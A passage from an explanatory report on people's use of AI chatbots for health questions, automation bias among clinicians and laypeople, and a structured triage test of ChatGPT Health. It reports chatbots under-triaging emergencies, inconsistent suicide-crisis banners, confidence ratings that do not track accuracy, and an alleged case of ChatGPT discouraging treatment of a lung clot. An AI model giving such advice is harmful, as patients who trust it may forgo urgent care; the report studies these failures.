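| Decision | Kikuchi and colleagues: US adults | KFF: US adults | Raynes and Maese: people who used AI for health in the past 30 days | Costa-Gomes and colleagues: health conversations |
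|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging symptoms | 25% | 27%, including general questions about conditions | 58% | About 5% |
| Understanding a result or diagnosis | About 20% for lab results, 21% for a diagnosis | 19% | 44% for medical information, 38% for a diagnosis or condition | About 1.4%, results only |
| Deciding whether to seek care | 15% | 16% | – | – |
| Choosing a provider | – | – | – | At most 2.5% |
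| Preparing for a visit | – | – | 59% | – |
| Weighing treatments | 22% | 19% | – | About 7.5%, on how treatments work |

The survey and log figures are far apart but don't conflict, because surveys count people and logs count conversations. Someone who has asked about symptoms once counts as much in a survey as someone who asks every week, while most of the conversations in a log are about other topics.

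**Judging symptoms** and **deciding whether to seek care** often happen in the same message, as they did for the woman with the tight chest. Pew and KFF both found that about 15% of US adults, or some 40 million people, have used a chatbot to help decide whether to see a doctor. In one in seven Copilot conversations about symptoms or conditions, the user was asking for someone else, such as a child or an aging parent.

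OpenAI's report includes a case of this kind. A woman's mother in Indonesia suddenly lost vision, and the family blamed tiredness. The woman, who was in San Francisco, entered the symptoms into ChatGPT and got a warning about dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. Her mother measured her blood pressure, found it was very high and went to the hospital. OpenAI has good reason to publish stories that end well, so the case illustrates this use but doesn't show how often it succeeds.

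**Understanding a result or diagnosis** has become a more common reason to ask a chatbot, partly because patients can see results before anyone explains them. Among people who had used AI for health, 28% told KFF that this was a major reason for using it. An explanation can also come too early to help. In *What Patients Are Really Looking for When They Turn to AI* (Sim, 2026), the urologist Ashwin Ramaswamy describes a patient waiting for the biopsy of a bladder mass. A chatbot could list cancer, irritation and inflammation as possible causes, but only the biopsy could show which he had, and Ramaswamy expected the list to make him anxious for three days.

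**Weighing treatments** with AI can lead patients to ask about options that their doctor had already ruled out. Another of Ramaswamy's patients was due for surgery on large bladder stones and an obstructed prostate. After researching his condition with AI, he asked about a procedure that blocks the arteries to the prostate. The procedure would not have treated some of his problems. Ramaswamy would never have suggested it, but now had to explain why.

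**Choosing a provider** is not among Pew's eight reasons, so the best figures come from Copilot. Finding a nearby doctor, clinic or specialist made up 43% of the conversations about getting care. Conversations about getting care or insurance made up 5.8% of the total, so the table gives 2.5% (43% of 5.8%) as an upper limit.

**Preparing for a visit** is common among recent users in the Gallup survey, 59% of whom had researched something with AI before seeing a doctor and 56% afterward. The question covers any research before an appointment, so it doesn't show how many people went in with a list of questions.

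### Why people ask a chatbot

In KFF's first poll, 65% of people who had used AI for health said speed was a major reason for using it. In the same group, 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, and 36% felt more comfortable asking in private.

Fewer users turn to AI because of cost or access, but cost matters more to those with low incomes. In KFF's survey, 19% of users said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a provider, and 18% that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Among users with household incomes under $40,000, 32% cited cost. The gap was wider in the Gallup survey, where 32% of recent users in households earning under $24,000 had turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. One in five recent users also said that a provider had dismissed or ignored them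 in the past.

Opening hours are another plausible reason. DHInsights, reporting further results from the Gallup survey, puts the share who wanted help outside business hours at 42%. OpenAI's best-known figure is that seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because those hours fill only 38% of the week, or 27% if weekends don't count. If people asked questions at a steady rate around the clock, 62% to 73% of the questions would fall outside clinic hours.

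The Copilot logs are more informative because they compare different times of day. Emotional wellbeing rose from 3.4% of health conversations in the daytime to 5.2% at night, and the share of symptom questions also rose. Part of this increase occurs because people ask fewer questions about work and study at night, which raises the shares of other topics.

OpenAI reports more than 580,000 health messages a week from US "hospital deserts," places more than a 30-minute drive from a general hospital. But its state-by-state table for a sample month adds up to about 555,000 messages, or roughly 130,000 a week. The report doesn't explain the difference, and outsiders can't resolve it because they have no access to the logs.

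### The products in use in late 2026

Among recent users in the Gallup survey, 61% had used a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and 55% had used AI built into a web search. Microsoft states that Copilot is not intended to diagnose or treat disease, although symptoms are among the most common things people ask it about.

Companies have also begun to offer versions made for health. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. It invites users to upload their medical records and health app data to get personalized recommendations, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians article *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. Microsoft followed with Copilot Health, and TechTarget connects that announcement to the company's research on what people ask. Copilot itself now searches US provider directories by specialty, location and personal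 preference, links to its sources, and displays answers written by experts at organizations such as Harvard Health.

A chatbot with access to a patient's records has some of the information a doctor would have. For the woman with the tight chest, it might find an old diagnosis of high blood pressure or an earlier ECG report. She would still have to describe that morning's symptoms.

Many people had uploaded medical information before these products became widespread. In KFF's first poll, 41% of those who had used AI for health, or 13% of all adults, had given a chatbot material such as test results or doctors' notes. Of those who had, 65% were concerned about the privacy of that information. Some users also upload photographs. In *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026), a dentist says that patients now arrive expecting extensive dental work because of how a chatbot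 interpreted a picture of their teeth.

### What people do with the answer

Americans generally want a person to check what AI does in their medical care, but when they use a chatbot at home, that check is up to them. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), which draws on the same June survey as Pew's chatbot report, found that about half or more accepted AI for analyzing scans and explaining lab results if a human made the final review. Sixty percent were uncomfortable with AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment in their own care.

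In a KFF survey, 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health in the past year said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who had asked about their mental health. The rest did not necessarily need to see anyone, since the most common topic in the Gallup survey was nutrition and exercise, which seldom calls for an appointment. Younger people were less likely to follow up. About 21% of all adults under 30 had used AI for physical health and then not seen a doctor about it, roughly twice the share among older adults.

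West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* reports that 14% of recent users said the chatbot's advice was why they "did not go see a healthcare provider" they otherwise would have seen in the past 30 days. Raynes and Maese put this at 14 million adults, but that number is hard to reconcile with their other results. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) estimates that just over 66 million people have ever used AI for health, and even 14% of that larger group is only about 9 million.

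Researchers also can't use the survey to separate harmful missed visits from harmless ones. They would need to know what was wrong with each person who stayed home, which neither surveys nor logs record. Someone who stays home with a cold saves time and money, but an untreated blood clot may be fatal. A Florida man has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment for a clot in his lung.

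There is little evidence on how often people check a chatbot's answer elsewhere. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people recruited online, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. About a fifth of those 63 had cross-checked what the chatbot told them, and about half had followed its advice. Both shares were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media. The sample is too small for precise estimates, and habits may have changed since. In KFF's May poll, 69% of monthly AI users felt confident they could tell true from false health information from AI, compared with 51% of people who used it rarely or never.

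Some patients hide their chatbot use from their doctor. Particle.news' *One-Third of U.S. Adults Now Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports on a survey by Zocdoc, a company that sells appointment booking. In that survey, 23% of patients had hidden their use and another 24% said they would, most often to avoid feeling judged. A doctor who doesn't know where a patient's idea came from can't easily correct it. In Pew's June survey, 71% of adults considered it extremely or very important for providers to tell patients about their own use of AI in patients' care.

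### Satisfaction and benefit

Most users like the answers they get. In Pew's June survey, 47% of health users called the information extremely or very helpful and 48% called it somewhat helpful. KFF found that 92% of those who had asked about physical health were at least somewhat satisfied, though only 19% were very satisfied. Fewer users trust the information. In the Gallup survey, about a third of recent users trusted it, about a third distrusted it and about a third did neither, and 11% said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe.

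In the Gallup survey, 46% of recent users also reported a benefit they are well placed to judge, feeling more confident when talking to a provider. Smaller shares said AI helped them identify a problem earlier (22%) or avoid an unnecessary test or procedure (19%). Users have more difficulty judging these benefits because, for example, a patient who skips a test does not learn what it would have found.

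Satisfaction is also high partly because Pew asked only people who currently use chatbots for health, which leaves out anyone who tried one, got a useless answer and gave up. And most minor illnesses clear up on their own, so a reassuring answer will usually seem right whether or not it was well founded. Measuring benefit requires a comparison group, as it does for clinicians' tools. In one controlled experiment with about 1,300 people in the UK, chatbot users were no better at identifying conditions or choosing what to do than people who could use any other resource, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*.

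## Whether the user can catch a wrong recommendation

Most people are satisfied with a chatbot's answer, but a satisfied user may have received a wrong answer and not noticed. The main argument for holding patients' tools to a higher standard than clinicians' tools depends on who notices:

1. Every tool is sometimes wrong.
2. A clinician can usually recognize the error.
3. A patient usually cannot.
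4. A tool for patients therefore has to be safer on its own.

US law relies on something like the second premise when it exempts some clinicians' software from regulation as a medical device. One condition of the exemption is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*.

### How often the tools are wrong

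AI tools sometimes give wrong answers, though error rates vary with the tool and with what counts as an error. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) reports that between 21.6% and 43.2% of the answers from four chatbots to 222 patient questions were problematic. Newer models have since replaced those chatbots. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a more careful system that answers questions from heart guidelines, checks each claim against the guideline text and corrects the ones that fail. An audit found 284 invented or false claims at the first pass. After correction, 32 answers, or 1.7% of the total, still contained a genuine error. At that rate, a clinic that asked 60 questions a day would get about one wrong answer a day.

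A reader can catch a false statement by finding something that contradicts it, but an omission is harder to notice. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) points out that if an answer describes a drug's benefits and leaves out a dangerous interaction, nothing in the answer shows the patient that anything is missing.

### Whether clinicians catch the errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, when the user follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, when the user fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. The opposite of automation bias is under-reliance, or rejecting correct advice. *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* calls under-reliance caused by too many alerts "rejection bias".

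Researchers measure automation bias by giving clinicians advice that the researchers know is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 19.8% correctly and the most experienced 45.5%. Sánchez cautions against applying these figures to practice, because the AI was simulated.

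In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied how a real product's mistakes affected ten readers from the UK's national breast screening program. The readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and read them again six weeks later with it. Among the 14 cancers that the software had missed, the median reader caught 71% without AI and 39% with it, a drop from about ten cancers to five or six. When the software misses a cancer, it gives the reader no particular area to inspect. On 14 healthy cases that the software had wrongly flagged, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers advise manufacturers to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false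 alarms.

Written advice from an LLM can mislead doctors too, even when they know it may be wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The scores also cover the three cases with sound advice, so the loss on the altered cases was probably about twice as large. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM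 Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Clinicians can accept bad advice and reject good advice in the same session. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and nine doctors to accept or reject 21 recommendations each, 11 of which were deliberately wrong. The participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the correct ones, although they reported less trust in the wrong ones. They learned after every case whether the AI had been right, so they could have noticed how unreliable it was. The exact figures are less dependable because the participants came from a paid online panel and nobody checked their credentials.

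Pathologists did much better in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomized crossover trial that used the model's own errors. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and in 12 of those 120 (10%), a pathologist adopted the error in a way that could have harmed the patient. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in a sample before seeing the AI's estimate. Wrong advice made them abandon a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This figure is also low, but the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right, so the rate per wrong recommendation must have been higher.

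Studies closer to practice also show that clinicians often fail to stop AI errors. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which automated ECG readings wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that most doctors let errors through in the study of AI-drafted replies to patients mentioned earlier, in which four of the 18 drafts were faulty. In the Nairobi clinics that use AI Consult, more than half of the harmful recommendations ended up in clinicians' final notes.

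The claim that clinicians can usually recognize an error is therefore too strong. Depending on the task, they miss anywhere from a tenth to well over half of a tool's errors. This is not entirely because the advice comes from a machine. In *Do as AI say*, doctors often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Most of the experiments also included far more errors than a hospital would tolerate, so they don't show whether clinicians would be more or less alert if errors were rare.

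### Laypeople and doctors in one study

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a well-known skin disease experiment comparing laypeople and doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the work under a different title in August 2026, and DHInsights covered it in *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

The researchers showed 623 laypeople 12 photographs each and asked whether each photograph showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Everyone got an AI's answers, ten right and two wrong. One group saw only the answer and the AI's stated confidence. The others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the answer, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by an LLM. The table gives the change in laypeople's accuracy, in percentage points.

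| Shown with the AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanations were the most persuasive, whether the AI was right or wrong. They still helped on average because the AI was right five times out of six. Accuracy rose by 7.7 points with an LLM explanation and by 4.8 with the bare answer. If the effects stayed the same size, explanations would beat the bare answer whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But average accuracy counts a missed melanoma the same as a harmless mole mistaken for melanoma, and most of the improvement with AI came from recognizing harmless moles.

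The 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph. Wrong AI answers barely changed their accuracy. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the study's lead author, Orson Xu, explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, whereas a layperson may use the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

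It is plausible that doctors are better than laypeople at catching wrong advice, but the experiment supports this less firmly than the headlines suggest. Without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, while the laypeople were right 69.7% of the time, so the doctors' accuracy had much less room to fall when the advice was wrong.

To compare people with different training on the same task, the researchers also gave the doctors' cases to 320 medical students. The share of participants who were right only when the AI was right was about 7 points higher among students than among doctors. That fits Xu's explanation, but it would also happen if the students were worse at the difficult cases, because anyone who would have missed those cases without help counts as deferring to the AI. Among doctors, the share who deferred in this sense rose by 19 points when they saw an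 LLM's explanation before making their own diagnosis.

A cleaner test would give patients and doctors the same flawed answer and ask both to find the flaw. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) came close by having five doctors and ten laypeople judge the same chatbot answers to 30 patients' questions. But the doctors rated accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople rated trustworthiness and ease of understanding, so the ratings can't show which group would have caught more errors.

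Other research on laypeople suggests that they catch some errors and miss many. Participants in *But it sounded confident* often spotted inaccurate medical advice from a chatbot, but they could miss errors, particularly when the condition was ambiguous or seemed low-risk. *Do No Harm?* (2026) found that, among 1,000 popular medical chatbots, how often a chatbot made things up had almost no correlation with how much people used it or how they reviewed it. If users generally noticed errors, less accurate chatbots should attract fewer users or worse reviews.

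A missed error can have serious consequences. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* mentions a ChatGPT user who was hospitalized with bromide poisoning after following advice on eating less salt. Few people without training in medicine or chemistry would know to be wary of bromide.

### What only the patient knows

The comparison so far favors clinicians because every experiment tested medical knowledge. But patients know how their symptoms developed, how they reacted to past treatments and what matters to them, so they may catch errors that a doctor would miss.

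Suppose a 70-year-old man tests positive for COVID-19 on a Monday and asks on Tuesday whether to take the antiviral nirmatrelvir-ritonavir. He has to qualify for the drug within five days of his first symptoms. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* mentions this limit as a reason such requests are urgent. A tool with access to his medical record recommends the drug.

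The man also takes simvastatin for his cholesterol. Ritonavir slows the breakdown of simvastatin, which can then build up and damage his muscles, so he should not take the two together. If the tool doesn't mention this interaction, a doctor or pharmacist who sees both names should notice, but the man has no reason to connect a pill he has taken for years with a treatment for a virus.

Suppose the tool deals with the simvastatin correctly but uses Monday, the date of the test, as the first day of symptoms. The man has had a sore throat since the previous Tuesday, so he is too late for the antiviral. The doctor sees nothing inconsistent in the record. The man knows about the sore throat, but he can correct the date only if the tool shows him which one it used, for example by including "because your symptoms began yesterday" instead of only naming the drug.

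A bad reaction missing from his record would work the same way. The tool could also get every fact right and still recommend something he doesn't want, such as a treatment whose side effects would bother him more than a few extra days of illness would.

This is a good reason to let patients check a tool's assumptions, but they still can't check them as well as doctors can. A doctor can get the missing information by asking when the symptoms began. *Using large language model to guide patients to create efficient and comprehensive* gives a request for the same antiviral as an example of a message in which patients may leave out that date, so the doctor has to write back. The man can look up interactions or ask a pharmacist, but he first has to suspect that there might be an interaction. The woman with the tight chest had the same difficulty with her breathlessness on the stairs.

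Patients seem willing to ask questions when an AI disagrees with their doctor, but this protects only those who see a doctor. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, patients seldom sided with the AI in such cases, and most asked for clarification or saw another doctor.

### Citations, explanations and warnings

Developers often add sources to an LLM's answers so that users can check them. In the study of 46 doctors mentioned earlier, each doctor first answered a dermatology question alone. The doctor then saw the LLM's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could revise their own. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* reports that when the doctor had been right and the LLM was wrong, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases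 if no passage seemed to support the LLM's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

The doctors had good reason to rely on the citations, because the LLM was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the doctors saw support in the citations and on 65.8% of the rest. When the citations seemed to support the LLM's answer, doctors corrected their own mistakes in 93 cases and gave up a correct answer in 15. Citations may therefore improve average accuracy while making the remaining errors harder to catch, because a passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without showing that the answer is correct. The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so they can't be sure that the citations caused the doctors to change their minds.

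Laypeople are less likely to catch a wrong recommendation. The same paper cites research in which citations increased people's trust in an LLM's answers even when the sources had been picked at random. Checking a source properly is also hard. In the cardiology system, software compared each claim with five short passages from the guidelines, and more than half of its objections were mistaken. A patient who checks a citation has to make the same judgments as the software, such as whether a passage applies to the right kind of patient and whether a contradiction is real.

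Explanations have helped clinicians in several experiments. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes one from Milan, in which six radiologists each read 200 mammograms and the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the AI's rating came first, the radiologists followed the altered ratings in 36.1% of cases. With heat maps showing what influenced the AI, they did so in 17.8%. The heat maps always came in the last session, so practice may explain part of the improvement. In a radiology experiment reported by Spitzer (2026), an LLM's step-by-step reasoning raised doctors' accuracy by 7.2% over a bare answer and helped them correct the LLM's errors. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* found a smaller gain of 2.8 points.

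Other results are less favorable. In a randomized study summarized in *AI Consilium*, visual explanations did not stop a systematically biased AI from lowering clinicians' accuracy. The primary care doctors in the skin experiment improved by 25.8 points with the answer alone and 17.7 points with an LLM's explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations did make those doctors' confidence a better indicator of whether they were right. An explanation may help when it directs an expert to something she can verify, such as a spot on the image. Laypeople can see the same spot but may not know what a dangerous one looks like.

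Statements of uncertainty have so far done little to help laypeople catch wrong recommendations. In *But it sounded confident*, participants generally rated the chatbot as confident even when its wording was tentative, and disclaimers made them only modestly more willing to seek a second opinion. In the skin experiment, laypeople who saw the AI's confidence next to its answer still lost 14.6 points when the answer was wrong.

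Another common proposal is to have users decide before they see the AI's answer. This made little difference in Milan, where radiologists changed a correct first reading to match a wrong AI rating in 33.9% of cases, almost as often as they followed a wrong rating shown before they made their own reading. Patients may not have an opinion to record before they see the AI's answer.

### How much of the argument survives

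Patients' tools still need to be safer on their own than clinicians' tools, but how much safer depends on how well clinicians catch errors. Suppose a clinicians' tool is wrong in 2% of cases. If clinicians accept half of the errors, as participants did in the study by Choudhury and colleagues, 1% of cases go wrong. A patients' tool with a 1% error rate would do equally well even if patients accepted every error. If clinicians accepted only a tenth of the errors, the patients' tool would need an error rate of 0.2% to match. The gap is smaller when clinicians check poorly because their own tools then need to be safer as well.

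Expertise also varies among clinicians. Inexperienced radiologists followed wrong advice more than experienced ones did, and a family doctor looking at an unusual rash may have expertise closer to a layperson's than to a dermatologist's. A tool that is safe for specialists may therefore be unsafe for other clinicians.

A better reason for holding patient tools to a higher standard is that a clinician's colleagues may catch what she missed, while a wrongly reassured patient at home has no one to catch the mistake. The errors that matter most in a patient's tool are therefore those that lead her to stop seeking care or leave out a danger she doesn't know about.

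Software can remove many false statements before the user sees them, as the cardiology system did, but omissions are harder to detect. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, LLMs did little better than chance at judging whether answers to patients were complete. Clinicians would still have had to review more than 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

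## How accurate chatbots are about symptoms and urgency

Patients miss many of a chatbot's errors, so it matters how many it makes. Researchers usually measure this by typing the questions themselves, which leaves out cases where a member of the public describes a problem badly or misreads the reply. They have tested chatbots on answering factual questions and on judging how urgently someone needs care.

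### Factual answers

Published error rates for factual answers range from under 1% to about 50%. Much of this variation comes from which questions the studies asked, in addition to how they defined an error.

The highest rate of problematic answers comes from an audit in *BMJ Open*, in which five chatbots gave 250 answers about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each subject judged 49.6% of the answers problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and declined to answer only twice, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. Their reference lists were 40% complete on average, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list.

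Half is probably too high an estimate for everyday questions. The researchers worded their questions to push the chatbots toward misleading answers (The New Daily, 2026), and they used free versions from February 2025. Still, a patient who already believes a false claim may word her question similarly.

*Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), which made news in June 2026, describes a week-long contest at Penn State in fall 2024. Thirty-four students and staff put 212 real or imagined health problems to a chatbot of their choice, and one of nine physicians rated each answer. According to the university's announcement, *Calling Doctor GPT*, accuracy was nearly 76%.

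That number depends on a generous cutoff. The physicians rated validity from 0 to 5, and an answer counted as accurate if it got at least a 3, or "average." Only 56% of the answers got a 4 or 5. The physicians also gave about a third of the answers a 3 or more for potential harm. But the contest offered $1,000 for the entry with the highest harm ratings, as well as prizes for the best answers, so some participants had a reason to look for harmful answers.

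Accuracy also varied by chatbot. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which gave two-thirds of the answers, was accurate 73.6% of the time, while GPT-4o was accurate 84.6% of the time, but on only 26 answers. Both models are now old. Connecting the chatbots to a medical school curriculum did not help. A panel of seven doctors and trainees preferred the plain versions of Gemini and Llama and had no clear preference between the two versions of ChatGPT. Penn State says the chatbots' error rate was roughly double that of human physicians, but the study can't support that comparison because its physicians only rated answers.

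*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, on 948 questions from real patients. An AI judge compared each answer with a physician's and rated 41.2% fully correct, 47.5% partly correct and 11.3% wrong. The older GPT-4o was fully correct in only 18.6% of cases and wrong in 11.7%, so GPT-5 was fully correct more often but wrong about as often. The "partly correct" ratings are hard to interpret because GPT-5's answers averaged 386 words and the physicians' 62, and an answer that differs from one doctor's brief reply isn't necessarily bad.

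Chatbots seem to rarely make things up when answering ordinary questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, five doctors flagged a made-up statement in at most one of 150 ratings for each of three chatbots. They also rated ChatGPT the most accurate of the three, but laypeople tended to find its more accurate and complete answers harder to understand.

The US government launched a chatbot, America.gov, on September 29, 2026, promising "simple answers only from official government sources." Céline Gounder, a doctor and CBS News correspondent, asked it 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects for *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, and reports that it got some right and some wrong. Her questions can expose mistakes, but they can't give an error rate for everyday use because they aren't a sample of what patients ask. A chatbot limited to official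 sources will also repeat any mistakes in those sources.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

A chatbot can get every fact right and still give dangerous advice about when to seek care. Ramaswamy and colleagues published the best-known test of such advice, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They tested OpenAI's health product over three days in January, within a week of its launch.

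They wrote 30 clinical scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions, for a total of 60 vignettes. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. Three physicians assigned each vignette to one of four levels: stay home, see a doctor in the coming weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Half of the vignettes had a single right answer. For the other half, which included a suspected blood clot in the leg, the physicians accepted either of two neighboring levels.

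The researchers then varied four details that should not affect the answer: the patient's race and gender, whether there was an obstacle to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. Each detail had two options, which gave 16 combinations for each of the 60 vignettes, or 960 responses in total.

ChatGPT Health did well on cases of intermediate urgency but badly on the most and least urgent ones. Among vignettes with a single right answer, it under-triaged 51.6% of the emergencies and over-triaged 64.8% of the cases in which the patient could have stayed home. It was right about 84% of the time at the two middle levels, judging from the published totals. Where the physicians accepted two levels, 96% of its answers matched one of them, and only three of 480 were less urgent than the physicians considered safe.

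The headline figure of 51.6% rests on only four vignettes, the only clear emergencies in the set. They came from two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood). ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and the ketoacidosis in five of 32. That makes 33 of 64, and in all 33 it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

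In its explanation of the asthma case, the chatbot listed a slightly raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing breathing, but then countered that the patient could still speak in full sentences. In the other case, it identified early or mild ketoacidosis and recommended treatment outside the hospital, although even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency.

After a referee questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers tested four textbook ones: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 responses lowers the under-triage rate from 51.6% to 17%. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often the product misses emergencies in general, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose. The referee also objected that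 the 960 responses amounted to far fewer independent tests, since changing the patient's details seldom changed the answer.

Public accounts of the result largely left out those qualifications. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) said that "the bots" had under-triaged 52% of emergency cases, though the researchers had tested one product. Sumant Ranji, who directs a center for diagnostic excellence at the University of California, San Francisco, cited the result in advising patients not to use public LLMs for triage for now (Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*). His advice also drew on a study with human users, and it may be sensible. But this test shows that ChatGPT Health could miss an emergency that builds gradually, even when given good information. That is a serious fault, because patients with such emergencies have the most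 to gain from being told to go in early.

The over-triage result is based on more vignettes, eight in total. ChatGPT Health told patients who could have been cared for at home to see a doctor in 95.3% of responses when it had only symptoms and history, and in 34.4% when it also had measurements. Most people at home have no laboratory results to type in, so the higher figure is probably closer to what they would experience. For emergencies, measurements did not reduce under-triage, which was 46.9% without them and 56.2% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

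### Changes to the patient's story

Of the four details, only reassurance from a friend or relative had a significant effect, and only in the vignettes with two acceptable answers. In those, it raised the share of responses that differed from the original advice from 3.3% to 13.3%. The woman with the tight chest might have received a different reply if she had added that her husband thought it was indigestion. Such a remark didn't always make the advice less urgent. Of the 40 responses that changed, with or without the remark, 21 moved toward less urgent care.

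The patient's race and gender made no statistically significant difference, but the estimate for race is too imprecise to rule out a large difference. The estimated odds of under-triage were about twice as high for Black patients, with a 95% confidence interval from half as high to more than seven times as high. Ramaswamy and colleagues say that their data do not demonstrate equal treatment.

ChatGPT Health also had to give a confidence rating with each answer, but these ratings would be little help to users in spotting wrong answers. Its average confidence was 79.3% when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong. This gap arose mostly because some vignettes were easier than others. Among responses to the same vignette, confidence did not predict accuracy.

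ChatGPT Health can also display a banner below its reply with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case description had no test results and in none of the 16 when it included normal laboratory results, though those results had no bearing on the danger.

The researchers then tested seven suicide scenarios, again in two versions each. The banner appeared for only four of the 14 vignettes. Three scenarios described a patient who had thought of a method, and the banner appeared for just one of their six vignettes. It appeared in 23 of 32 responses for a patient who had daily suicidal thoughts but no method in mind.

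Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* quotes Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, saying the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk." Seven scenarios are too few to support that claim, and the researchers wrote in their reply to the referees that they found no systematic relationship between the alerts and severity. Unpredictable alerts are still a problem, because a safeguard that appears for only some patients in danger can't be relied on for any of them.

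### Whether the test format caused the failures

The prompt required ChatGPT Health to pick one of four lettered answers using only the information in the message, even if it would normally have asked a question first. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that these instructions turned a conversation into an exam and caused much of the triage failure.

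They tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 17 scenarios of their own, including an asthma attack and ketoacidosis. In 1,275 trials, the models received exam-style instructions like the original ones. In another 850, they received messages in a patient's everyday language with no instructions. Two LLMs sorted the free-text replies to these messages into the four levels of urgency.

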